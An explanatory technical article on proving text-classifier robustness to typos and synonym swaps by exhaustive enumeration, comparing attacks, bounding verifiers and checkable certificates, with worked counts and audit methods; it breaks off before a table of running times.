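# Proving by enumeration that a text classifier is robust, searching for counterexamples, and checking the certificates

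## What is the difference between finding a counterexample and proving that there is none?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed list of classes. It might label film reviews as positive or negative, sort news stories by subject, or pick out spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the characters or words of a text into numbers, pass the numbers through layers of arithmetic, and produce one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

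Small changes to a text can change the label a classifier gives it, even where a human reader would see no difference in meaning. Researchers call a classifier robust at a text if no change of an agreed kind, such as a few typing errors or synonym swaps, makes it mislabel the text. One mislabelled version is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but proving the claim requires accounting for every permitted version, and a single long sentence can have more than a million. An attack is a program that searches for a mislabelled version, and a verifier is one that tries to show that none exists.

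### Scores, margins and permitted changes

Suppose a text x has the correct label y. The margin m(x) is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class. If a review is negative, and the classifier gives 2.1 to "negative" and 1.4 to "positive", the margin is 0.7 and the predicted label is right. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −0.7 and the predicted label is wrong.

The permitted versions of x, together with x itself, form its perturbation set S(x). *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) builds one such set from typing errors, with up to three per text. Each error replaces a letter with one particular neighbour on an American keyboard. The example review, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 26 letters, so there are 26 versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three,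 or 2,951 in all. The classifier correctly labelled the original as negative but labelled the version with "sern" for "seen" as positive.

For synonym swaps, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each position in the text a list of allowed words, including the original word, and lets every position vary at once. The number of versions is the product of the lengths of the lists. Other definitions limit the number of edits. The set in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) contains every text that can be made from the original with at most k character insertions, deletions or replacements. The limit on the number of edits, here k, is the radius of the set.

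With these pieces in place, both claims fit on a line each:

- Robust at x: for every z in S(x), m(z) > 0.
- Not robust at x: there is a z in S(x) with m(z) ≤ 0.

A counterexample, or adversarial example, is a text z in S(x) with m(z) ≤ 0. The claims that one exists and that none exists are negations of each other, so exactly one is true. The definition doesn't require that a human reader would accept z as a harmless variant. For example, one of the synonym swaps that Huang and colleagues permitted turns "fails loudly in execution" into "fails aloud in execution". The changed text counts as a counterexample because it flips the label.

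Published definitions of robustness differ in small ways that affect comparisons between results. Abad Rocamora and colleagues require a margin strictly above zero, whereas Huang and colleagues also accept a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie between two classes. A larger difference is which label the classifier must keep. *CERT-ED* (2024), which treats edit-distance sets, defines robustness relative to the class that the classifier predicts, even if that class is wrong. Under that definition, a program that answers "positive" to every text is robust everywhere, although it mislabels every negative review. The definition above uses the correct label, so a text that the classifier mislabels before any change is its own counterexample.

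### What one text can settle

Anyone who receives an alleged counterexample z can check it in two steps. The first is to confirm that z belongs to S(x). For typing errors, this means comparing the two texts letter by letter, counting the differences and looking up each replacement in the keyboard table. For synonym swaps, it means looking up each word in its list. The second step is to run the classifier on z once and read off the margin. The result holds regardless of whether the attack found z through the network's gradients, a faulty heuristic or a lucky guess.

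A search that finds no counterexample produces nothing comparable. Suppose an attack tries 500 of the 2,951 versions of the review above and the classifier labels all 500 correctly. Those runs show that 500 margins are positive. They leave open whether the classifier labels the other 2,451 versions correctly, unless a further argument connects their margins to the ones already measured. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, distinguish formal verification from both attacks and testing because neither can guarantee the absence of errors.

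The same imbalance shows up in the way people use verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants to know whether every input that meets some condition P leads to an output that meets some condition Q. The standard query language, VNN-LIB, can only express queries about whether an input with given properties exists, so the user has to negate the claim by hand, ask for an input that meets P but whose output violates Q, and hope that the answer is "unsatisfiable". If the answer is "satisfiable", the verifier can print the offending input and the user can try it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" may come with nothing the user could test.

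*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a certifying algorithm as one that returns a witness with each answer, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program, the checker, can use to confirm that the answer is correct. Its introductory example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring. If it is no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because alternating the colours around such a loop gives both ends of the last link the same colour. The user only needs to see why this loop rules out a colouring, and does not have to trust the program or know that every network without a two-colouring contains an odd loop.

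That example shows that a negative can have a short proof. "No two-colouring exists" is a claim about every possible colouring, and one loop proves it. Similarly, subtracting x + y = 1 from x + y = 2 gives 0 = 1, so the two equations have no common solution. McConnell and colleagues show that every unsolvable linear system has such a witness, a list of multipliers that combines the equations into a contradiction. They also discuss formulas of propositional logic. An assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula is a short witness, but proving that no such assignment exists may take exponentially many steps if the proof uses resolution, a standard rule of inference. Whether a universal claim has a short proof thus depends on the structure of the problem. Robustness of neural networks is much more like the logical formula than the linear equations, and the resemblance is exact enough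 to prove.

### Why short proofs of robustness are not expected in general

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow at most as a fixed power of the size of the question. "Does S(x) contain a counterexample?" is in NP, with the counterexample as the witness. "Is the classifier robust at x?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP.

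Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, placed the search for a violating input among the hardest problems in NP. Their networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause then becomes

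1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network computes this value for each of the n clauses and adds the results. The sum reaches n exactly when the choice satisfies the whole formula.

Katz and colleagues begin their proof with inputs that are either 0 or 1, and that part carries over to text almost unchanged. Take a text of k words, each with one permitted synonym, and encode the original word as 0 and the synonym as 1. Each of the 2^k versions of the text then corresponds to one way of assigning true and false to the k variables of a 3-SAT formula. Let the margin be n − ½ minus the number of true clauses, where n is the total number of clauses. The margin is −½ if every clause is true and at least ½ otherwise, so the text has a counterexample if and only if the formula has a solution. A method that quickly decided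 robustness to word swaps for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

The original proof had gaps. To show that the problem lies in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input and run it through the network, but they didn't limit how many digits the guessed numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange supplied the limit and also repaired the step from 0-or-1 inputs to continuous ones. Text needs neither repair, because the witness is a string at most a few characters longer than x and the choices are already discrete. Sälzer and Lange also showed that one hidden layer and a single output are enough to make the problem hard, so the hardness is difficult to avoid by simplifying the network. The hardness is not specific to ReLU either. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) reports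 that finding the best combination of substitutions is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, a much simpler family of functions.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) concludes that the "for every input" question is coNP-complete, even for ReLU networks only four units wide. If every robust case had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, though no one has proved it, so they don't expect every robust case to have such a proof.

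The result concerns the worst case over all networks, including ones built to encode a logic puzzle, and a trained classifier may be far more tractable. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers for which a bound that takes two passes through the network to compute is enough to settle many test inputs. The travelling-salesman problem also offers some encouragement. Proving that no shorter round trip exists is likewise a universal claim attached to an NP-complete problem, yet McConnell and colleagues cite a certified optimal tour of 85,900 cities. The proof divides the possible tours into groups and puts a lower bound on the length of the tours in each.

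The radius also matters, because the reduction needs every word to be free to change. If the radius stays fixed at three and each letter has one permitted replacement, a text of n letters has roughly n³/6 versions. That number grows as a fixed power of n, so trying them all counts as "quick" in the theorist's sense. The full list of margins is then a proof of robustness, but it can be long. In Huang and colleagues' film-review data, the largest typing-error set at radius three has 1,436,026 members.

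### What random testing leaves open

Instead of running the classifier on all 1.4 million versions, a tester may run it on a random sample. Unlike a failed attack, this supports a numerical statement about the versions the tester didn't run. If a share p of the set consists of counterexamples, the chance that n independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So if 3,000 draws turn up no counterexamples, the tester can say with 95% confidence that counterexamples make up at most about 0.1% of the set.

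In a set of 1,436,026 texts, 0.1% is about 1,400 counterexamples, and the definition of robustness allows none. If the set contains exactly one, 3,000 random draws have about a 0.2% chance of finding it. To find it with 95% probability, a tester who never draws the same text twice has to run 95% of the set, about 1.36 million texts. The tester may as well run the remaining 5% too, since that gives a proof if no counterexample turns up. A tester who draws with repetition needs about 4.3 million runs, three times as many as running every text once.

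Uniform sampling also rarely tests single errors, though these are surely the most common in ordinary typing. The size of this set matches a text with 205 replaceable letters: the original, 205 versions with one error, 20,910 with two and 1,414,910 with three. Versions with three errors make up over 98% of the total, and a sample of 3,000 contains on average less than half a text with a single error. It would be sensible to sample each group separately or run all 205 single-error versions, but the three-error group could still contain an undiscovered counterexample.

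An attack is usually much better than random drawing at finding counterexamples, because it steers towards texts with low margins. However, the texts it tries are not a random sample of the set, so the formula above does not apply to them. 3,000 unsuccessful steps therefore do not show that the failing share is below 0.1% or any other figure. If the counterexamples are in parts of the set that the heuristic never reaches, the attack can fail every time it runs.

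The difference between a rare failure and an impossible one matters most when someone chooses the typing errors deliberately. If the errors are random, a failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable. An attacker, however, needs only one counterexample and can keep searching for it.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input that has none. Neither property is enough by itself, since a program that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. (Some papers use "sound" more broadly. Katz and colleagues apply it to both answers of their solver, so "satisfiable" must also be correct.) Exhaustive enumeration, which runs the classifier on every member of S(x), is sound and complete if the list includes every member and the runs are correct.

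A complete verifier always reaches an answer eventually, but it may take too long to be useful. The completeness proof for Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, shows why. Each ReLU is either active, where it passes its input on, or inactive, where it returns zero. Once the solver has fixed one of these two cases for every ReLU, standard methods can solve the remaining system of linear constraints. A network with r ReLUs may require up to 2^r such systems. The networks in their experiments had 300 ReLUs each, and Reluplex is usable on them only because it can usually discard most of the cases without examining them. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers in general still face exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete ones avoid it by solving an easier, approximate problem.

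The approximation can be too wide, but it must not leave out any possible result. Jia and colleagues compute a range that is certain to contain every loss (a measure of the classifier's error) that any permitted version of the text can produce. If the whole range corresponds to correct labels, the classifier labels every version correctly and the certificate is sound. If part of the range corresponds to a wrong label, there may be a counterexample, or the range may be wider than the true values. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases, so it withholds the certificate.

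In terms of margins, let m* be the lowest margin anywhere in S(x), so that robustness means m* > 0. Every text an attack tries has a margin of at least m*, so the lowest margin found is an upper bound on m*. A sound verifier of the bounding type computes a lower bound. The classifier is robust at x if the lower bound is above zero, and not robust if the upper bound is zero or below. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the attack has found no counterexample and the verifier has not proved that there is none. More computing time may narrow the gap between the bounds, but an incomplete method is not guaranteed ever to close it.

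### Four accuracies and their order

Each claim so far has been about a single text. Published results usually average over a set of test inputs, and four different averages have similar names.

| Accuracy | A test input counts if | Name in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the classifier labels the text itself correctly | nominal accuracy |
| Attack | the label is still correct after a given attack | adversarial accuracy |
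| Exhaustive | the label is correct on every member of S(x) | oracle accuracy |
| Certified | the label is correct and a verifier certifies the input | IBP-verified accuracy, after their bounding method |

They stand in a fixed order:

certified ≤ exhaustive ≤ attack ≤ ordinary.

The derivation goes input by input. If a sound verifier certifies an input, the input has no counterexample, so it also counts towards exhaustive accuracy. If the classifier is right on every member of S(x), it is right on whichever member the attack returns, so the input counts towards attack accuracy. If the classifier mislabels x, the attack succeeds immediately because x belongs to S(x), so only inputs that are labelled correctly without an attack can count towards attack accuracy. Each group of inputs therefore contains the one before it, so each percentage is at least as high as the one before.

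When exhaustive accuracy takes too much computation, certified accuracy gives a lower bound on it and attack accuracy gives an upper bound. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the result of verification as "a sound lower bound on the robust accuracy". If certified and attack accuracy are equal, the exhaustive accuracy is known without enumeration. If they are far apart, the cause may be a weak verifier or a weak attack, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

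The order holds only if all four figures come from the same classifier, test inputs and perturbation set, and comparisons across papers often break these conditions. In the film-review experiments of Huang and colleagues with up to three typing errors, a network trained for verification had an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1%, while a conventionally trained one had an attack accuracy of 36.5%. These figures don't contradict the order, because they come from different networks. Differences in the perturbation set can also reverse the order. An attack that may insert characters can push attack accuracy below an exhaustive accuracy that covers only replacements, and verified accuracy at radius one can exceed exhaustive accuracy at radius three.

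Soundness is the hardest condition to confirm from outside, because it depends on the program that actually ran, and a correct theorem about the method does not guarantee that the program is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness problems in earlier certifiers, some in the design and some in the code. If all the other conditions hold, a certified accuracy above the attack accuracy would reveal such a fault, since at least one input would have both a certificate and a counterexample. A certified accuracy below the attack accuracy does not rule out a fault. If a verifier certifies 60% of the inputs and 65% survive the attack, there may still be a false certificate among the 60%, so the results have to be compared input by input. Even this comparison exposes only the false certificates for which the attack finds a counterexample.

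## How does exhaustive enumeration prove robustness, and how is the proof checked?

Exhaustive enumeration is the simplest sound verifier. It needs no theory of the network, only the scores that the network produces. The program takes a text x, its correct label y and the rules that define the perturbation set S(x), and then works through these steps:

1. Set the lowest margin so far to infinity.
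2. Generate the next member z of S(x), starting with x itself.
3. Run the classifier on z and compute the margin m(z).
4. Unless m(z) > 0, stop and report z as a counterexample.
5. If m(z) is below the lowest margin so far, store it. Go back to step 2.
6. When no members are left, report "robust", the number of texts run and the lowest margin.

The wording of step 4 matters because a numerical error can produce a margin of "not a number", a special value for which every comparison with an ordinary number is false. A program that stops only if m(z) ≤ 0 would therefore continue past such a text, whereas one that continues only if m(z) > 0 would stop.

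The procedure is sound because the program runs the classifier on every member of S(x) before it can report "robust", and step 4 stops it if any member z has m(z) ≤ 0. It is also complete because, if there is no counterexample, step 4 never stops the program, and it reaches step 6 after as many runs as S(x) has members. The proof requires that S(x) is finite, that the generator leaves nothing out, and that the classifier always gives the same scores for the same text. It doesn't depend on layers or activation functions, so it holds equally for a convolutional network, a transformer or a list of handwritten rules.

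Edit rules for text usually give finite sets of texts. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) describe a small language for writing such rules in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, and every specification in it yields a finite set by construction. Some verifiers instead use the set of all points in a ball or cube around the list of numbers that represents a text inside the network. As *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* notes, such a region contains infinitely many points, so no program can try them all.

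The lowest margin in the report is the exact value m*, whereas attacks give only upper bounds on m* and bounding verifiers give only lower bounds. A "robust" result means every margin was above zero, so it also holds for readers who count ties as robust. If the program stops at a margin of exactly zero, those readers need to let it continue, because a later text may have a negative margin. If the program generates texts in order of the number of edits and stores the minimum margin for each number, one run at radius three also settles radii one and two.

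### The film review with 26 letters

Huang and colleagues count 2,951 altered versions of the review "you 've seen them a million times .". Each of its 26 letters has one permitted replacement, and up to three letters can change. This gives 26 versions with one change, 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 with two, and 26 × 25 × 24 / 6 = 2,600 with three. With the original text, the program has 2,952 texts to run.

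Reproducing the published figure of 2,951 altered versions also confirms that the edit rule allows only letters to change in this text. The apostrophe and the full stop have neighbouring keys too, and if the rule had allowed replacements for them, there would be 28 positions and 3,682 altered versions.

For this review, the enumeration stops early, at the version with "sern" for "seen". That typo replaces the eighth letter, so a program that runs the original and then the single typos from left to right reaches it by the ninth run. HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose replacements, had missed it. The program has to run the whole list only if the review is robust.

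### Predicting the size of the set

Other rules allow more than one alternative per position. Let m_i be the number of alternatives at position i, not counting the original symbol, and multiply out the product

P(t) = (1 + m_1 t)(1 + m_2 t) ⋯ (1 + m_n t).

Each factor 1 + m_i t stands for one position. Choosing the 1 leaves the position unchanged, while choosing m_i t changes it in one of m_i ways and raises the power of t by one. The coefficient of t^k is thus the number of versions with exactly k edits, and the sum of the coefficients from t^0 to t^r is the size of the set at radius r, including the original.

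For example, if three words have two, zero and three synonyms, the product is (1 + 2t)(1 + 3t) = 1 + 5t + 6t², so there is one original, five versions with one swap and six with two. Setting t = 1 gives 12 = 3 × 1 × 4, the product of the list lengths, which is the size of the set in Jia and colleagues' setting, where every word may change at once. If each position has exactly one alternative, the coefficients are the binomial numbers from the review above.

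Instead of expanding the whole product, a checker can keep r + 1 running totals, c_0 to c_r, starting with c_0 at 1 and the rest at 0. For each position i, it adds m_i × c_(k−1) to c_k, working from k = r down to k = 1. For 205 letters and a radius of three, it takes 615 updates to predict the length of a list of 1.4 million texts.

This makes published sizes open to audit. Huang and colleagues report the largest set in their film-review test data as 206 texts at radius one, 21,116 at radius two and 1,436,026 at radius three. The following is arithmetic on those figures, not a calculation from their paper. A text with 205 replaceable letters, which matches the size at radius three, matches the other two as well:

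| Radius | Versions with exactly that many typos | Running total with the original | Published maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 206 | 206 |
| 2 | 20,910 | 21,116 | 21,116 |
| 3 | 1,414,910 | 1,436,026 | 1,436,026 |

The agreement is a sensitive test. If the text had 204 replaceable letters and one of them had two alternatives, the set at radius one would still have 206 members, but the set at radius two would have 21,115, one fewer than the published number. For the news data, 721 letters give 722 texts at radius one and 260,282 at radius two, which also match the published figures. These maxima include the original text, but the figure of 2,951 does not. This small inconsistency does no harm here, but a checker who compares counts has to know which convention applies.

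For synonym swaps, the published maximum set sizes at radii one, two and three are 49, 674 and 5,136, and these cannot all come from one text. If they did, the numbers of versions with exactly one, two and three swaps would be 48, 625 and 4,462. The synonym counts m_i would then add up to 48, their squares to 48² − 2 × 625 = 1,054, and their cubes to 48³ − 3 × 48 × 625 + 3 × 4,462 = 33,978. But no m_i could exceed 32, since 33² is 1,089, so the cubes could add up to at most 32 × 1,054 = 33,728, which is less than 33,978. The table lists the maximum at each radius separately, so this is not an error. A text with one very long synonym list can have the largest set at radius one, while a text with many short lists has a larger set at radius three. Auditing the word-level sizes therefore requires the value of m_i for every position.

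The formula is correct only if different choices of edits always lead to different texts, which isn't the case with insertions and deletions. With an alphabet of 26 letters, there are 234 ways to make a single edit to the word "seen": 100 replacements, 130 insertions and 4 deletions. These produce only 229 different words, because some edits give the same result. Deleting either "e" gives "sen", and inserting an "s" before or after the first letter gives "sseen". When the rules allow insertions or deletions, the checker needs either a count of distinct texts, which takes more care to derive, or a second program that lists them.

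### What a usable record contains

A bare report of "robust, lowest margin 0.31" gives an outsider nothing to repeat. A record that someone else can check has to contain:

- the text, its correct label and a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file;
- every preprocessing step, in order, such as lower-casing, cutting long texts and splitting text into tokens;
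- the edit rules, including the table of alternatives, the radius and the parts of the text that may change;
- the order of generation, so that "entry 700,000" refers to one definite text;
- the number of texts run, broken down by number of edits;
- the lowest margin and the text that produced it;
- the scores for every member of the set.

The scores for 1,436,026 versions and two classes take up about 11.5 megabytes at four bytes per score. The texts don't need to be stored, because the rules and the order of generation are enough to recreate them.

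The edit rules need the most detail, because they determine which texts are within radius one. With one keyboard neighbour per letter, the largest set at radius one has 206 members for film reviews and 722 for news. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues enumerated every text within one character insertion, deletion or replacement, their largest sets had 33,742 and 85,686 members. They drew the characters from the whole dataset, so a checker needs that exact alphabet to reproduce the numbers. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance relative to a chosen subset of deletions, insertions and substitutions, and notes that the distance depends on direction if the subset contains deletions but not insertions. Under such a rule, one edit turns "seen" into "sen", but no number of edits can turn "sen" into "seen".

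Rules that combine several kinds of edit must also specify how the edits interact. Zhang and colleagues limit each kind separately and forbid two edits from touching the same part of the original text. In one of their examples, "nice" may become "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and one pair of adjacent vowels may be swapped. "This house is nice" then has six versions, including the original. A second generator that applied the synonyms before the vowel swaps would also produce "This house is plaesant", for a total of seven.

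Their paper's example of stop-word deletion could also mislead anyone who rebuilds the generator. The example removes "are" and "at" from "They are at school", but the experiments use the list in the appendix, which consists of "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of". None of those words appears in the sentence, so it allows no deletions, and a checker who worked from the example would enumerate the wrong set.

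Preprocessing can change the set just as much. Huang and colleagues cut news texts to 300 characters during training, but their largest published set of test versions for one text has 260,282 members at radius two. That count implies 721 replaceable letters, so the cut cannot have applied to that text at test time. A checker who copied the training setup would find at most 300 replaceable letters and 45,151 versions. Where deletions are allowed, the order of the steps also matters. Cutting the text and then deleting a character leaves 299 characters, whereas deleting first moves the 301st character into the last place.

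A record should also state which parts of the text could not be edited. For news stories, Zhang and colleagues allowed edits only within the first 30 or 35 characters, because the full sets of edited texts were too large to enumerate. Their best network has an exhaustive accuracy of 86.8% for up to two swaps of adjacent characters combined with up to two keyboard errors. That figure is exact, but only for typing errors in the first 35 characters of a text that may be 300 characters long.

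### Checking the list and checking the labels

Given such a record, a checker must determine whether the list covers the whole set and whether the classifier labels every entry correctly.

The checker can confirm that the list covers S(x) without running the classifier. It checks that every text on the list belongs to S(x), using the same membership test as for an alleged counterexample, that no text appears twice, and that the length of the list equals the size of S(x) from the formula. A list that passes all three checks must be complete, because if any text were missing, the list could reach that length only by including a repeat or a text outside S(x). The list can also be compared with one from an independent generator, ideally written by someone who has worked only from the written rules. If the two lists differ, either one of the programs has a fault or the rules are ambiguous.

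There is no such shortcut for checking the labels. One entry's score doesn't guarantee the next entry's, so a full check means running the classifier on every member again. The checker is simple, but it takes as much computation as the original program. (Cryptographic proofs of execution, covered in a later section, are meant to avoid this.) The checker also has to allow for small differences in scores between machines, which matter only for margins close to zero.

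For a single text, a partial re-run has the same weakness as random testing. If an auditor re-runs 10,000 random entries out of 1,436,026 and exactly one recorded label is false, the chance that the sample includes it is 10,000 / 1,436,026, or about 0.7%. Re-running the entries with the lowest recorded margins is a sensible check for rounding errors, but it does not guard against a faulty or forged entry, which may have a large recorded margin.

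Partial audits are much better at finding widespread faults than rare ones. A sample of 10,000 entries has a more than 99% chance of catching a fault that corrupts one entry in 2,000. The auditor should choose the sample only after the record is final, so that nobody can prepare the entries that will be checked.

Spot checks also work well for exhaustive accuracy if the auditor samples whole texts. The network that Huang and colleagues trained for verification has an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1% on 1,821 film reviews, or about 1,331 robust reviews. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of these at random and enumerates each one in full. If 5% of the 1,331 claims were false, the chance of picking none of the false ones would be about 0.5%. So if all 100 claims hold, the auditor can report with high confidence that the true accuracy is at most a few points lower, but has proved nothing about the reviews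 outside the sample. The other 490 reviews are quick to check, since one counterexample is enough to show that a review isn't robust.

### How enumerators go wrong

Exhaustive searches can contain errors, as a well-documented case in mathematics shows. A projective plane of order ten would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, in which any two lines meet in exactly one point. In 1989, Lam, Thiel and Swiercz reported a computer search that found no such plane, and an independent search in 2011 had the same result. Both used purpose-built programs and left no evidence that others could check. In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020), Bright, Cheung and colleagues repeated the search with general-purpose logic solvers that output a checkable proof. They confirmed that no plane exists but found that the earlier searches had miscounted at intermediate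 steps.

The search covers 45 cases and lists the possible partial arrangements in each. The 1989 counts differ from the certified ones in eight cases. In seven they are too high, which may have meant only wasted effort. In case 39, for example, the old count is 1,010, exactly twice the certified count of 505. In case 16, however, the old search listed 5,958 arrangements when there are 8,040, so it missed at least 2,082. The surpluses and the shortfall almost cancel out, so the totals, 639,624 and 639,075, differ by less than 0.1%. Comparing the grand total with a rough estimate would not have revealed the errors, which is a good reason to record counts separately for each number of edits.

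The 2011 total differs from both of the others. Nobody can now find out what went wrong, because the code and data from the earlier searches no longer exist. Earlier searches of a different case were also faulty. In *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2019) had already found partial planes that those searches missed because of undiscovered bugs.

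An enumerator for text is far simpler than these programs, but it can fail in similar ways. Four faults deserve a test of their own:

| Fault | How it can hide a counterexample | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted edits | A loop skips the last letter, or the final incomplete batch never runs | Compare the number of stored scores with the formula, separately for each number of edits, and compare the list with an independent generator's |
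| Wrong deduplication | The program treats two different texts as the same and runs only one | Turn deduplication off and compare the verdict and the lowest margin |
| Truncation | The program cuts off the end of the text, so that late edits never reach the network | Change the last letter and inspect the exact input to the first layer |
| Caching | The program reuses scores from another text or an older model | Empty the cache, shuffle the order and compare every score |

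The program should count the scores that come out of the network rather than the texts that the generator produces. If it processes 1,436,026 texts in batches of 1,000 and drops the incomplete last batch, 26 texts never reach the classifier, but the generator's count still includes them. Counting scores can still miss errors caused by truncation and caching, because the program produces a score for every entry, but some of the scores belong to a different text.

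Whether deduplication is safe often depends on preprocessing. Merging "Seen" and "seen" is safe only if the classifier converts everything to lower case, as it does in the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. The test in the table, running without deduplication, is similar to a check used in the search for projective planes. Bright and colleagues used symmetry to avoid listing equivalent arrangements, then checked coverage again without that shortcut. The second check involved 56,157,420 arrangements instead of 650,370 and took about 150 times as long, but it did not depend on the theorem that justified the shortcut. A tester can do the same for text on a few short examples.

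A planted counterexample tests the whole program at once. The tester picks one text from the set and adds a few lines of code that force a wrong label for that text alone. This code goes directly in front of the network, after the preprocessing and the cache. A correct enumerator must report the planted text. Good choices are a text with its last letter changed, the last text generated, and a text with three neighbouring letters all changed. A successful test shows that the program reaches the planted texts, though it could still miss others.

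### Why there is less to trust than with bounds

The trusted base of a certificate is everything that has to be correct for the certificate to prove robustness. For enumeration, it consists of the edit rules, the generator, the preprocessing, the classifier's code, and a few lines of code that compare and count. The classifier's code is an exception because it can contain bugs, as long as it is the same code that runs in service. If a bug distorts the scores, the enumeration measures the same distorted scores that users get.

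A verifier that computes bounds needs additional components, each justified by a theorem. Huang and colleagues start with the texts that differ from the original by a single edit and represent each as a point in the network's input space. For a radius of δ, they move each point δ times as far from the original, and the region these points span contains every text with up to δ edits. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to several kinds of edit and prove that the region contains every permitted text. The verifier then has to carry bounds for that region through every layer, using separate code for each type of layer, and rounding errors must never make the bounds too narrow.

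An error in one number can break this chain without any visible sign. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the text is "cc", and the rules allow one letter to move back a place in the alphabet and one to move forward. The correct scaling factor is two, the sum of the two limits. With a factor of one, the region would leave out "bd", and the verifier could certify "cc" even if "bd" were a counterexample. If an enumerator left out "bd", a count of its list would show one text missing, but the bounding verifier produces no list that could be checked this way.

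The certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a different theorem, which gives an upper limit on how much one edit can change the margin. Dividing the margin by that limit and rounding down gives a radius within which the label cannot change. The limit is the product of one factor per layer, so a factor that is too small would make the certified radius too large.

Some bounding verifiers also do much of what an enumerator does. Huang and colleagues' method generates every single-edit text and passes each one through the first layer, so a missing entry in the keyboard table would affect it too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their own method with interval bounds for insertions and deletions, and they had to run the early layers on every member of the set before computing any of those bounds. The interval-bound verifier therefore depends on a complete generator as well as the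 bounding code.

Enumeration reduces the amount of code and theory that someone has to trust, but not the number of operations. For the largest film-review set, all 1,436,026 runs have to be correct, because a memory error in any one could hide the only counterexample. By contrast, once the single-edit texts have gone through the first layer, interval bounds need only an upper and a lower pass through the rest of the network, whatever the radius.

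## How large a perturbation set can be enumerated?

Huang and colleagues enumerated keyboard typos up to radius three for film reviews and radius two for news, and describe the next radius as infeasible for both. They reached radius five with synonym swaps, which offer fewer alternatives. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who allow any character edit, ran out of time at radius two.

| Texts and edit rule | Last radius completed | Largest set there | Largest set one radius further |
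|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, keyboard typos | 3 | 1,436,026 | 72.9 million |
| News, keyboard typos | 2 | 260,282 | 62.5 million |
| Film reviews, any character edit | 1 | 33,742 | roughly 570 million |
| News, any character edit | 1 | 85,686 | roughly 3.7 billion |

The last column contains calculations made for this report, not published results. The values for keyboard typos come from applying the counting formula to texts with 205 and 721 replaceable letters. The values for character edits are half the square of the set's size at radius one, because squaring counts most texts with two edits twice, once for each order of the edits.

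Most texts have much smaller perturbation sets than these maxima. However, the robust texts, whose sets must be enumerated in full, tend to be longer than the others. In one group of networks for which Abad Rocamora and colleagues enumerated perturbations at radius one, the robust news texts averaged 248 characters and the other news texts 221. For film reviews, the averages were 110 and 93.

Their networks had a single convolutional layer and ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Enumerating the perturbation set at radius one took 2 to 4 seconds per text for short film reviews, 15 to 29 for news, and 130 to 262 for the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset. For a collection of fake-news articles, it took at least 972 seconds per article, so they tested 50 articles instead of the usual 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 articles would have taken more than 11 days for each network.

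These sets are tiny compared with those in which every word may change at once. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10^31 versions per IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. A high radius also produces very large sets. *RS-Del* (2023) calculates that enumeration at radius 128 needs more than 10^308 runs when each symbol in a sequence has 255 alternatives.

### Running time on current hardware

Recent measurements of classifier speed differ widely. The small text encoder in *ModernVBERT* (2025) processes about 5,000 short search queries per second on one H100 GPU. A large encoder in *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), also on an H100, takes 0.69 milliseconds per text in a 512-token setting (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads), or about 1,450 texts per second. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports 76,200 tokens per second for a base-size encoder, or about 150 texts of 512 tokens.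 *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports 84 to 93 texts per second for the same kind of encoder, and less than one for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The large encoder is faster here than the base-size ones, so the test setup must affect speed a great deal, and each figure is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The following table gives the running time on one GPU for different set sizes. The first column of times applies only to short texts, and the last is optimistic because it assumes one full run per second.

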